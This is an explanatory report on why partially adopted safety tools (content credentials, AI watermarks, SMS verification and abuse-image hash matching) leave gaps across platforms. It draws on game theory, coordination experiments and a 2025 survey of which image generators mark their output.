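# Partly adopted safety tools and the weakest-link problem across online platforms

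## How the safety tools work and where gaps open

Companies that make AI tools or run online platforms use technical defences against deception and abuse. Makers of AI image, video, sound and text generators add marks to the output so that software can recognise it later. Social networks ask new users for a phone number, which makes fake accounts more expensive. Hosting services compare uploads with lists of known abusive images. Each tool works only where a company has put it into use, and adoption is usually partial, meaning that some companies have done so and others have not. An adopter is a company that has put a given defence into use, not one that has only promised to. Partial adoption matters because people who want to deceive or abuse others can often turn to a company that has not adopted the defence. How much protection then remains depends on how each tool works and where it can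 fail.

In October 2025, The Washington Post tested how eight social platforms handle AI-generated video (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Its reporters generated a clip with Sora, a video app that OpenAI had just released. The file carried Content Credentials, a signed record of its origin, and the reporters confirmed that the record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted the clip to each platform with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube added a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", in a description that viewers had to click to open. At the time, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group that sets the standard for these records.

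### Signed records

A Content Credential starts with the tool that makes the file, which may be a camera, an editing program or an AI generator. The tool writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard assertions and requires two of them in every record. One gives the actions performed, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, ties the record to the file with a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from the file's data and changes if the data change at all. The tool then gathers references to the assertions into a single structure, the claim, and signs it with a private key that only the signer holds. In an example from C2PA's specification, a camera writes its own details, a thumbnail and the hashes into the record and embeds the record in the JPEG.

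Anyone with suitable software can check the signed record. The software verifies the signature and traces the signer's certificate to an authority on C2PA's trust list, much as a web browser does for a website. It also recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the record. If everything matches, the user knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since. C2PA is explicit that the check does not establish whether the signed statements are true. When someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program signs a new record that lists the earlier version as an ingredient, so the file's recorded history can grow with each edit.

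The record is vulnerable because it is stored beside the picture as metadata and is bound to the exact data. When a user uploads a video, a platform normally re-encodes it into smaller versions for different screens and connections. Software that does not support the standard copies the picture into the new file without the record. Copying the old record across would not help much, because its hash would no longer match the data. Changing one bit is enough to detach the record, according to Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*. The platform would have to sign a new record that declares the conversion. A screenshot breaks the link more thoroughly, because the phone builds a new file from only the pixels on its screen.

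This loss, known as stripping, often involves no intent to deceive. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI-made video to his laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on. As an optional remedy, C2PA lets the signer store a copy of the record in an online repository, where it can be found using a watermark in the content or a fingerprint computed from it. Fingerprints match near-duplicates as well as exact copies, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results of fingerprint searches. The remedy also requires someone to run the repository and the platform to query it, so more companies have to take part.

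### Watermarks

A watermark avoids the problem of the lost attachment because the signal is in the content itself. SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, and the fullest public account of the image version comes from Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*. The system has two parts. An encoder, f, changes an image x by amounts too small to see, and a decoder, g, tests whether an image carries the change. Engineers train the two together on this problem:

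minimise E[ loss(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + loss(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here τ is a randomly chosen everyday alteration, such as compression, rotation or a colour filter, and d measures how different two images look to a person. Training penalises the decoder for missing the mark in an altered copy and for reporting a mark where there is none. The limit ε caps how much the mark can visibly change the image. Gowal and colleagues tested against 30 such alterations. After training, they set the decoder's threshold so that very few unmarked images trigger it.

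That training explains why a watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys a signed record. But a watermark can't hold much data, because a stronger or longer message needs a more visible change. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits (17 bytes) in a 512-by-512 image, which is enough for an identifier but far too little for an editing history.

Text leaves less room for a watermark. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and picks one using a random number. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude models derive this randomness from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more closely than chance would explain. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, also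 describes a simpler related method, the green list method, in which the key sorts candidate words into favoured and unfavoured groups and the model is more likely to choose favoured ones.

Suppose the key to a green-list watermark favours half the candidate words at each choice. Ordinary text of 200 choices would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take seven, so a count of 130 would be strong evidence of the watermark. In a passage of 20 choices, the same proportion would be 13 favoured words against an expected ten, which could easily be luck. Short passages are therefore hard to test. So are facts and computer code, where only one continuation is right and the key cannot affect the choice. A positive result shows that Claude probably had a hand in the text, but not whether it wrote, translated or heavily edited it.

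Anyone can check a signature, but watermark detectors are kept secret because a person with unlimited access to one can use it to learn how to defeat or imitate the mark. Fairoze and colleagues compared existing approaches and found none that resists forgery, survives ordinary changes, and lets anyone check for the mark. They proved that a scheme with all three properties can exist, but building it would need image-comparison models much harder to fool than today's.

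Each company controls its own detector. Anthropic limits text detection to vetted groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, along with some enterprises that have legal duties to check, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI lets the public upload images and audio to a checking page, which covers only output from OpenAI's tools. When the page finds nothing, the result is inconclusive, because the file may have lost its marks or come from a tool that never added any. OpenAI now puts both signed metadata and a watermark on its images because, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the metadata carries more detail while the watermark lasts longer.

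### The five steps from generator to viewer

A mark helps a viewer only after it has passed through several hands.

| Step | Who controls it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The generator adds a mark | The company behind the AI tool, or whoever runs a freely downloadable model | The tool, version or file type has no marking |
| The mark survives the upload | Anyone who handled the file earlier, then the platform | Conversion or re-encoding drops it |
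| The platform reads the mark | The platform and, for watermarks, the holder of the detector | The platform does not check, or has no detector |
| The platform shows a label | The platform | There is no label, or it sits behind a click |
| The viewer understands the label | The viewer, within the platform's design | The wording is vague, or the viewer scrolls past |

Losses compound across the five steps. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, viewers would see a label they understood on 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of AI-made items. If one step never works, no items get such a label, however well the other steps work. The order of the steps can vary a little. A platform may read the record on arrival, label the item and then discard the record, so its own users see a notice but anyone who downloads the clip has no record to check.

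Platforms control most of the middle of this chain, but regulators, as Mantzarlis observes, have focused mostly on the makers of generators. He also thinks platforms accept a low detection rate for AI material from elsewhere and leave much of the disclosure to the people who post it. The Star (2025) reported that Sora and Google's rival tool Veo both put visible marks and invisible metadata on their videos, partly so that platforms could detect them automatically, but OpenAI has no say in what another company does with the file. Google is in a different position with its own output, since it makes Veo and runs YouTube. Membership of the coalition does not by itself close the gap. TikTok was already a general member when the Post ran its test, and it took a steering committee seat in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

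### Fake accounts and known images

A fake account misstates who runs it, and one operator often runs a great many. The platform itself controls every defence against these accounts.

SMS verification is the most familiar safety tool. A new user gives a phone number, and the platform sends it a short-lived code, which the user enters. A correct code shows that the person could read a message sent to that number at that moment, but not who they are. A platform can cap the accounts per number, so an operator who wants ten thousand accounts needs a large supply of numbers. However, resellers rent out numbers for a single message, at much lower prices in some countries than in others. SMS verification therefore adds a cost to each account but doesn't stop anyone willing to pay it.

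Tests for automated signup are designed to stop people from saving labour by creating accounts with software. Some are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Others run unseen and check the network address, the browser, the typing speed or the number of registrations from one device. People who automate signups get past the puzzles by paying others to solve them or, increasingly, by using AI models that can. Stricter tests also turn away honest newcomers, which every platform has a commercial reason to avoid.

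Later removal catches some of the accounts that get through registration. By then the platform can see behaviour that was not visible at sign-up, such as accounts from one batch following the same targets or posting the same text within minutes of each other. Staff or software then suspend them. The operator loses the money spent on the accounts, but the accounts work until they are suspended, so removal after two hours protects users far better than removal after two months.

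Hash matching detects material that someone has already identified. A child-protection hotline or similar body keeps a list of digital fingerprints of confirmed abusive images, and a participating service checks the fingerprint of each upload against the list. These are usually perceptual fingerprints, which stay nearly the same when a picture is resized or recompressed, unlike the cryptographic hash in a Content Credential. Fairoze and colleagues mention child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and intimate images shared without consent among the current uses. The service can block or report a match without a person looking at the picture again. The method misses new images because they are not on the list, and it does nothing on a service that does not run it.

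### Ways round an adopter

Someone who wants to pass off an AI-made video as real can use a tool that doesn't mark its videos. The Post reported that a version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible logo nor Content Credentials, although the consumer app added both. Marking is even harder to ensure with freely downloadable models, because whoever runs the model can skip the marking step.

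People can also remove the mark. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reported that within a week of Sora's release, guides to removing its visible logo were circulating on large platforms. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but Gowal and colleagues regard perfect security as impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. They also worry that someone could forge a watermark onto a picture to give it a false origin.

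The remaining way to avoid a label is to post on a service that does not check files for marks. Even if the generator has marked the file correctly, the audience there sees no label. The same tactic works against the other defences. An account seller can concentrate on a network that asks for no phone number, and a person who shares abusive images can choose a host that does not compare uploads with known images.

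How these routes affect everyone else depends on the kind of problem. In a weakest-link problem, everyone is only as protected as the least protected member. For example, viewers can safely treat unmarked video as genuine only if every capable generator marks its output and the marks survive. A single good generator without marks makes that assumption unsafe for all viewers, including customers of the companies that do mark. In a weakest-target problem, the attacker hits only the least protected member. Image hosts are often in this position. The host that does no matching attracts the abusive uploads, and a host that adopts matching protects itself even if no others do.

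Displacement is the movement of harmful activity from a defended place to a less defended one. If a platform adopts a safety tool and then receives 100 fewer abusive uploads a month, but 60 of those turn up elsewhere, the tool has displaced 60 and prevented 40. Counting only that platform's uploads would suggest that the tool had prevented all 100.

Deceivers can evade watermark checks by changing platforms or by changing generators, depending on which audience they need. A deceiver who will settle for any audience can leave a platform that checks for watermarks and post on one that does not, in which case the first platform has still protected its own users. A deceiver who needs that platform's audience will look for a generator that adds no watermark. Against this second kind of deceiver, the platform's checks are limited by how many generators add watermarks, which the platform does not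 control.

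## What game theory and laboratory games predict when only some defend

Economists studied partial protection long before online platforms existed, usually through the examples of city walls, levees and military alliances. They treat protection as something each member of a group pays for and the others may share, and ask how much the members will provide when nobody can compel them. The answer depends largely on how their separate efforts combine.

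### Minimum, sum and maximum

Economic theory had traditionally assumed that contributions to a shared good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside that one. If xᵢ is the effort of member i and X is the protection that the group ends up with, the rules are:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

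The sum rule fits a city wall whose strength depends on its builders' total labour. The minimum fits a wall of uneven height, because the enemy climbs over at the lowest point. The maximum fits a city with several walls, of which only the highest matters. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to the first paper, also gave a formula for cases in between, which ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights produce the sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces the weakest link.

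Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, turned the three rules into a model of computer security. Member i gains vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. It chooses its effort to make this as large as possible:

P(X)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ

P(X), the probability that the system holds, rises with X, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Varian looked for the Nash equilibria, the sets of choices in which no member would want to change its own choice if the others kept theirs.

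Under both the sum rule and the best-shot rule, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the members match one another, and the member with the lowest ratio limits how much effort they all make.

Suppose a system holds with probability P(X) = 1 − e^(−X), where X is the effective effort, and two companies each pay 1 per unit of effort. The first gains 10 if the system holds and the second gains 2. Alone, the first would choose enough effort for 90 percent protection and the second would stop at 50 percent. If their efforts add up, protection is 90 percent and the second company pays nothing. If only the lower effort counts, protection is at most 50 percent, because the second company will go no higher and the first has no reason to. In that case, a planner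 maximizing their combined gains minus costs would choose 83 percent.

That gap comes from differences between the companies. Varian showed that when all members are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, whatever its size. Under the sum rule, identical members fall further short of the best outcome as the group grows. Hirshleifer had also concluded that the weakest-link rule lessens underprovision and the best-shot rule worsens it. A member that shirks under the weakest-link rule lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it has little to gain by shirking. But where costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include a member for whom protection is expensive, and that member lowers protection for the whole group.

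Even identical members may not reach the best equilibrium. Any common level of effort from zero up to the ceiling is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to do more. Varian found that if one member moves first where the others can see it, the group ends up at the highest of these levels. He also found that it can work to set a legal standard of due care and make members who fall below it liable for the others' losses, partly because the standard gives everyone the same level to aim for. Making members pay for every failure, however careful they had been, does not generally work under the weakest-link rule.

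### When the attacker chooses the least protected

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, put the weakest-target problem into the same kind of model. Each of N players starts with M, faces an attack with probability p and loses L if the attack succeeds. A player can buy protection e, from 0 to 1, at unit cost b. It can also buy self-insurance s, from 0 to 1, at unit cost c, which reduces the damage after a successful attack, as a backup does. For a company that hosts images, quick removal of bad uploads would have a similar effect. The payoff is:

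Uᵢ = M − pL(1 − sᵢ)(1 − Hᵢ) − b·eᵢ − c·sᵢ

Hᵢ is the protection player i actually receives. In the weakest-link game, it equals the lowest e in the group. In the weakest-target game, it is 0 for whoever has the lowest e and 1 for everyone else.

Grossklags and colleagues proved that this second game has no equilibrium in fixed choices. The player with the lowest protection can escape the attack by spending slightly more than the next player, who then has the same reason to spend more again. Eventually the contest costs more than the attack would, and someone does better by dropping to zero and accepting the loss. The others then cut back to just above zero, and the climb starts again. In the only kind of equilibrium, the players choose their protection at random. When self-insurance is too expensive to be worth buying, the probability that a player chooses e or less is:

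F(e) = 1 − (1 − b·e/(pL))^(1/(N−1))

This implies a great deal of waste. A player who chooses zero is certain to be the target and expects to lose pL. In equilibrium every other choice must be exactly as good, so each player expects to lose pL through spending, damage or both. The group therefore loses N times pL, although the attacker hits only one player and does expected damage of pL. With three players and a pL of 30, the group loses 90, of which 60 is spending that only determines who is attacked.

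In the weakest-target game, a planner would leave one player with no protection and give the others slightly more than none, an arrangement no player would choose voluntarily. The total cost would fall to a single expected loss. Grossklags and colleagues suggest using a decoy system as the sacrificed player, built to attract attackers and to lose little when they break in. For almost all values of the costs and losses, players in this game spend more on protection than is best for the group, while in the sum and weakest-link games they tend to spend too little. In all of these games, each defender ignores how its effort affects the others. That effort helps protect them in the sum and weakest-link games but sends the attacker to them in the weakest-target game.

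The conclusion that protection is mostly waste assumes that protection only diverts an attack and never stops one. Grossklags and colleagues also analysed a version in which the least protected player's own effort can defeat the attack. If protection costs no more than self-insurance, everyone in that version protects fully and no attack succeeds. Image hosts that can match known images are closer to this version. But in *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents*, Grossklags and colleagues let the players differ and found that one player with expensive protection is enough to eliminate the full-protection equilibrium. That player buys self-insurance instead, the others cut their protection to just above its level, and the players again compete not to be the least protected. A small host that finds matching costly to run could be such a player.

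### Reasons to wait

A company may hold back even when it would gain from a defence, because what the defence is worth depends on what others do. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, explained this with airlines that decide whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens removes the risk from bags it checks in itself, but a bomb can still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that does not screen. In their numerical example, an unscreened bag of the airline's own causes a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.2. A bag from an airline that does not screen causes the same loss with probability 0.1, and screening costs 185. The expected cost to one airline is then:

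| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not | 200 | 280 |

Each airline wants to screen only if the other does, so both screening and neither screening are equilibria, though both airlines prefer the first. A small fine for not screening, just over 5, would get them out of the worse equilibrium because each airline would then find it worthwhile to screen even if the other did not.

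Kunreuther and Heal also asked how the problem grows with the number of members. A bomb explodes only once, so an airline in a group of ten will still screen, even if no other airline does, when the cost is below 181, about the same as in a pair. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, and there a member will protect itself when no one else does only if the cost is below pL(1 − q)^(n−1), where q is the chance of catching the virus from another member. With the same figures, this limit falls from 180 for two members to 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty. A deceptive video is more like the virus, since users can keep copying it from one platform to the next.

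The same logic can also favour adoption. When each new adopter makes the defence more valuable to the rest, a few early adopters can tip everyone else into adopting. Heal and Kunreuther, in a later paper also called *Interdependent Security*, characterised the smallest group that could tip the others and showed that it is also the cheapest. Under this model, regulators or industry bodies have a reason to concentrate on a few members, if they can identify the right ones.

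Uncertainty about the attacker's next move gives another reason to wait. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, modelled a single defender with 25 possible threats to an asset worth $1 million. In each round the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked threat, if it is profitable. The defender knows what each defence costs but is unsure which threat the attacker will find cheapest. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance to invest buys 12 defences, while one who can add more later starts with 9. The second defender suffers attacks in 6.1 percent of rounds instead of 2.4 percent, but earns a return of 52.8 percent on security spending instead of 31.2 percent. With high uncertainty, the defender with a single chance buys no defences, while the one who can add more later still buys 7.

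Böhme and Moore took the pattern partly from card fraud, which moved to unprotected kinds of payment after British banks introduced PINs. They count only the defender's own costs, so a platform that waits to see which abuse arrives may be acting rationally even if its users, or people on other platforms, bear much of the damage.

### An illustration with three platforms

All of these models assume targets of equal size, but online platforms clearly differ in size. The following figures are invented to show how that affects the results. Suppose three platforms have reach 100, 60 and 10. An attack costs 5 per platform, a defence blocks 80 percent of an attack's reach, and the attacker's gain and the public's harm each equal the reach that gets through. The attacker knows which platforms are defended.

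| Who adopts | The attacker picks one platform | The attacker uses all three | One copy anywhere does the full harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 170 | 170 |
| The largest | 60 | 90 | 170 |
| The two largest | 20 | 42 | 170 |
| All three | 20 | 32 | 34 for a single attempt |

An attacker who picks one platform starts with the largest. When that platform adopts the safety tool, an attack there yields 20, so the attacker moves to the middle platform and total harm falls from 100 units to 60. Of the 100 units removed from the largest platform, 60 are displaced and 40 are prevented. When the middle platform also adopts, an attack there yields 12 and an attack on the smallest yields 10, so the attacker returns to the largest, where the yield is still 20. Adoption by the smallest platform then prevents no further harm, because the attacker would not have gone there.

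These moves also change who has reason to adopt. At the start, the middle platform gains nothing from a defence, since nobody attacks it. Once the largest platform adopts, the middle one would save 60 by following. The public would save only 40, because the attacker would return to the largest platform and do 20 of harm there. The smallest platform never has a reason of its own to adopt. Adoption spreads here because each adopter pushes the attacker towards the next platform, whereas in Kunreuther and Heal's model it spreads because each adopter removes a risk that the others could not remove themselves.

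When an attacker posts everywhere, harm adds up across platforms, and each platform's defence reduces it in proportion to the platform's reach. The first adoption reduces harm by 80, the second by 48 and the third by 10. The third defence would block only 8, but an attack on the smallest platform would then yield 2 and cost 5, so the attacker stops posting there.

The last column could describe an intimate image shared to humiliate the person in it, where any public copy is enough. One undefended platform, however small, is then as useful to the attacker as three, so the harm doesn't fall until all adopt. Once they do, the benefit depends on why the defence fails one time in five. If it always fails on the same files, a file blocked on one platform will be blocked on the others too, and the expected harm is 34. If each upload instead has an independent one-in-five chance of getting through,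 an attacker who tries each platform once succeeds 49 percent of the time. Each attempt costs 5 and brings an expected 34, so the attacker gains by trying again until one gets through.

### What decides the outcome

The illustration assumed that an attacker could switch platforms without losing anything. Suppose instead that switching lowers the attacker's payoff by k, because the attacker would have to buy new accounts or build a new following. After the largest platform adopts, the attacker stays if 20 is at least 60 − k, so if k is 40 or more. The first adoption then cuts harm from 100 to 20 rather than to 60. k is high for a scam that depends on a following built over years on a single network, and close to zero for an operator with a file and no audience. But if the attacker can, with no loss of payoff, switch to a generator that adds no marks, harm stays at 100.

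Harm also depends on what an attack costs. With two adopters, the best remaining option in the illustration yields 20, so an attack that costs more than 20 is no longer worthwhile and harm drops to zero. Varian reached a more general form of this result by adding an attacker to the model. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to what it protects, is lower than the attacker's cost relative to the prize, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to spend only enough to deter it. Otherwise, the defender has to spend up to its limit and the attacker keeps attacking. Measures that make attacks more expensive, such as SMS verification, can therefore make a partly adopted filter more effective.

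How much harm the first adopter prevents depends on how the platforms differ in reach. If all three had reach 60, an attacker who picks one platform would respond to the first defence by moving to another, and harm would stay at 60 until the last platform adopted, when it would fall to 12. With reach 100, 95 and 10, adoption by the largest platform alone would reduce harm by only 5, because the attacker would move to the second largest. Partial adoption prevents the most harm from this attacker when one platform is far larger than the rest and is among the adopters. Adoption by the smaller platforms alone would prevent nothing, because the attacker would already be on the largest.

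Copies can also carry harm back to an adopter. Suppose that users pass an attacker's post along to a share s of the audience on each of the other platforms, and that the copies get past the adopters' checks, as a screen recording that has lost its signed record would. An attack on the largest platform then does 100 + 70s of harm, and one on the middle platform does 60 + 110s. The largest platform's adoption therefore prevents 40(1 − s), which falls to zero as s approaches 1. When s is a quarter, harm goes from about 118 with no adopters to 88 with one, 50 with two and 24 with three. The smallest platform's adoption, which made no difference without copying, now cuts harm by more than half, because attackers had been using that platform to reach the other two audiences. With two adopters, the smallest platform becomes the attacker's best choice once s passes only about 7 percent.

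Defences that attackers cannot see displace fewer attacks onto other targets. Kunreuther and Heal compare a burglar alarm advertised by a sign, which sends the burglar to a neighbour, with a hidden alarm, which may discourage burglary across the whole area. They cite a hidden car-tracking device whose buyers received less than a tenth of its social benefit. In the illustration, an attacker who thinks it less than 50 percent likely that the largest platform is defended will attack it anyway. If the platform does have the defence, harm is 20 instead of the 60 that would follow from a public announcement. However, a company that hides its defence gives up the chance to tip other companies into adopting it by example. Attackers can also detect the defence by uploading something and watching what happens, so secrecy is likely to help most against people who attack once.

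### Weakest-link games in the laboratory

The standard experiment on the weakest-link problem comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. The payoffs in dollars followed this formula:

pay = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

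If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Any outcome in which all players choose the same number is an equilibrium. Choosing 7 is risky because it pays only $0.10 if even one other player chooses 1.

*When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), describes groups of 14 to 16 people who played ten rounds and whose choices quickly fell to the worst outcome. In some sessions the experimenters then removed the penalty for choosing above the minimum, and the groups soon reached the best outcome. When the penalty returned for five more rounds, the groups fell back again. Two people who played each other repeatedly reached the best outcome, but pairs that the experimenters reshuffled did not. Other researchers saw the same collapse in groups of 6 to 14.

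The payoffs help explain why group size matters so much. A player who expects the others to choose either 7 or 1 should choose 7 only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the player needs to be just over 50 percent sure of that person. With 14 others who choose independently, the player needs to be about 95 percent sure of each one. Grossklags and colleagues make the same point about their own weakest-link game, in which a slight rumour that one member may defect can make protection collapse in a large group.

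Later experiments tested what helps a group recover from poor coordination. Brandts and Cooper set up small "firms" of four employees whose pay depended on the lowest effort among them and on a bonus. Groups usually coordinated poorly while the bonus was low. *A Change Would Do You Good* reports that raising the bonus improved coordination, but large increases worked no better than small ones, and later cuts did little damage. Brandts and Cooper's explanation, quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Coordination (Games) in Organizations* (2006), is that the increase signalled to everyone to move at the same moment. Nearly all the employees raised their effort, and if enough of them raised it sharply, the rest generally followed. A modest subsidy or a common deadline might do the same for companies that already want to adopt safety tools, provided each can see that the others face it too.

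Communication also helps groups coordinate. In a second experiment, managers could raise employees' pay or communicate with them, and Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, found that communication worked better. Without a manager's intervention, groups always fell into coordination failure. Devetag and Ortmann also report an experiment in which players could send only a costless message naming the number they intended to choose. These messages quickly brought groups to the best outcome in the same game in which the 1990 groups, who could not communicate, had failed.

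Large groups can coordinate well if they start small. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, began with small groups, which coordinate more easily, and added newcomers who knew the group's history. These groups coordinated well at sizes where groups formed all at once did not. For a technical standard, the parallel would be a small coalition that gets its defence working, then recruits others and shows them its record.

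The strongest result comes from weakest-link games in which players could choose their partners. Riedl and co-authors ran these games with groups of up to 24 people, and players with this choice reached the best outcome whatever the group size. Their total gains were 40 to 60 percent higher than in games without the choice. In the early rounds, high performers excluded low performers, who then learned to raise their effort. Kunreuther and Heal had proposed something similar for airlines, which could refuse transferred bags from any carrier that does not screen. Exclusion is less effective against a host that attracts abusive material and does not want to belong to the group.

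Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from the original collapse. Devetag and Ortmann quote the economist Colin Camerer's judgement that coordination failure is common, but they conclude that it is probably the exception, both in laboratories and outside them. They argue that talking, repeated contact and watching what others do help groups to succeed, and that these are normal in real life. This seems right for the large AI companies and platforms, which meet in standards bodies and can follow one another's announcements. It is less convincing for thousands of small hosts and for the people who publish free AI models. Many of them have never been in touch with one another, so their situation is closer to that of the silent group of 15.

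### From student players to companies

Most of these experiments test one part of the theory, whether people with a common interest can coordinate on it. The evidence on free riding is also fairly good. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players move one after another and found, as the theory predicts, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. These results make it reasonable to expect people to understand the basic incentives of a weakest-link problem when someone explains them clearly.

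Companies rarely know their payoffs as clearly as the players in these experiments did. The players, typically university students, had a printed table showing what each combination of choices would pay, and everyone had the same table. A platform does not know what a defence is worth to its rivals, and the value may differ enormously between a network with a billion users and a forum run by two volunteers. Such differences produced the large gap in Varian's model, but the standard game leaves them out. A student can also go from 1 to 7 in the next round for a few cents, while a platform may need months of engineering work before its choice has any effect.

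The minimum game also leaves out rivalry. Every player loses when one chooses a low number, so nobody wants anyone else to fail. But platforms compete for users and advertisers, and a company may not mind when abuse moves to a competitor. Grossklags and colleagues assume in their model that one person decides for each company, but the security team, the lawyers and the people responsible for growth may want different things. Learning how companies weigh these interests requires evidence from the companies themselves.

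The games of Van Huyck and colleagues, Brandts and Cooper, Weber and Riedl also have no attacker; the lowest number chosen reduces payoffs automatically. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) describes an earlier experiment by Kovenock, Roberson and the economist Roman Sheremeta that did include an attacker, who needed to break only one of several targets. Neither side could see the other's choices in advance. When the side that committed more force always won a target, theory predicted that attackers would pick a single target at random, and they did so more than 80 percent of the time. When extra force only improved the odds, theory predicted an attack on every target. Attackers did that less than 30 percent of the time, and almost 45 percent of the time they still concentrated on one.

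That result gives some support to models in which the attacker chooses a single target. It does not show what the attacker does when the defences are visible and the targets differ in size, as in the three-platform illustration. When Grossklags and colleagues published the weakest-target model, they were planning laboratory tests of their security games and had already noticed that players often try different strategies to learn how the game works. Real attackers can do the same as often as they like, because uploading a file takes little effort.

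## Measurements of which AI generators mark their output

Deceivers can evade checks for marks by switching to a generator that adds none, if they lose nothing by switching. The switch is easier when fewer generators mark their output. Researchers can measure how many do by making images with each generator and examining the files. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) did this for 50 popular image systems in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*.

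### Fifty image systems in 2025

Rijsbosch and colleagues sorted the systems by who controls the model, the trained network that generates the image. Ten came from companies that run their own models, such as OpenAI, Google and Adobe. Fifteen were products, such as Canva and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, that use another developer's model and disclose which one. Ten ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for others to download. The other fifteen were apps and websites that offer images under their own brand without naming the model they use.

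The researchers chose systems largely by search ranking. To find companies with their own models, they searched Google for "AI image generation" and kept those that offered free use in Europe. They ran the same search on Google and in Apple's App Store to find 30 products that use other developers' models, 15 from each. From Hugging Face, they took the five most downloaded image models that visitors could run from the model's own page, plus five trending image apps.

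The researchers made at least two images with each system on its standard settings. The first prompt, "A PhD student", was neutral. The second openly asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, to test whether any system labelled deepfakes in particular. If a system refused the second prompt, they asked for a fake photograph of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They tried several models when a system let users choose.

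To look for marks, the researchers first read each provider's documentation and any public code. They then extracted each image's metadata with ExifTool, a standard program, and ran C2PA's public verification tool. They could obtain only two watermark detectors, one from Google and one from an open-source library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. They ran both on images from all 50 systems. Finally, they looked for visible logos or notices.

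They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38 percent:

| Kind of provider | Systems | Added a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that run their own models | 10 | 8 |
| Products that name the outside model they use | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Products that do not name their model | 15 | 3 |

Of the 19 systems that marked images, twelve used metadata, five of them in the form of Content Credentials, and eight used an invisible watermark. Google's Gemini used both. Metadata was more common, although it is much easier to lose. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of the images, so only 14 of the 50, or 28 percent, appeared to mark consistently.

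Nine of the study's systems (18 percent) put a visible logo or notice on the picture. In five of those, the user could remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription, which leaves four systems (8 percent) with a mark that stays on every image. The lower figure is the relevant one for deception, since someone who wants to deceive will remove the mark if they can. None of the nine treated deepfakes differently from other images, and only two of the ten companies with their own models used a visible mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues think these companies avoid visible marks because customers dislike them, while some smaller firms use a removable logo to sell subscriptions.

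The 38 percent could be too low, because a company can add a watermark without publishing a detector or mentioning it. Meta, for instance, described a watermark for its images but did not release a detector. The figure could also be slightly too high, because a statement in the documentation was enough for a system to count as marking its output. A few products had no download button, and saving their images another way may have lost some metadata.

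### Marks lost between the model and the product

The gap between the first row of the table and the others comes partly from how companies build image products. Nearly all the outside models that products named came from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, or were adapted from their models. Both developers supply watermarking code with at least some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no watermark in images from many products that use those models. Stability AI's own website, DreamStudio, marked its images, but none of the five models the researchers ran on Hugging Face did. Three of these were Stability AI's Stable Diffusion models, and the other two were Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev and an adaptation of it.

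The mark goes missing because most systems add it in a separate step, after the model has made the picture. A company that downloads the model can skip that step, deliberately or by oversight. SynthID for images also adds its mark afterwards. Gowal and colleagues explain that Google chose this approach so that one system would work with any generator, although it then had to limit the loss of speed and image quality.

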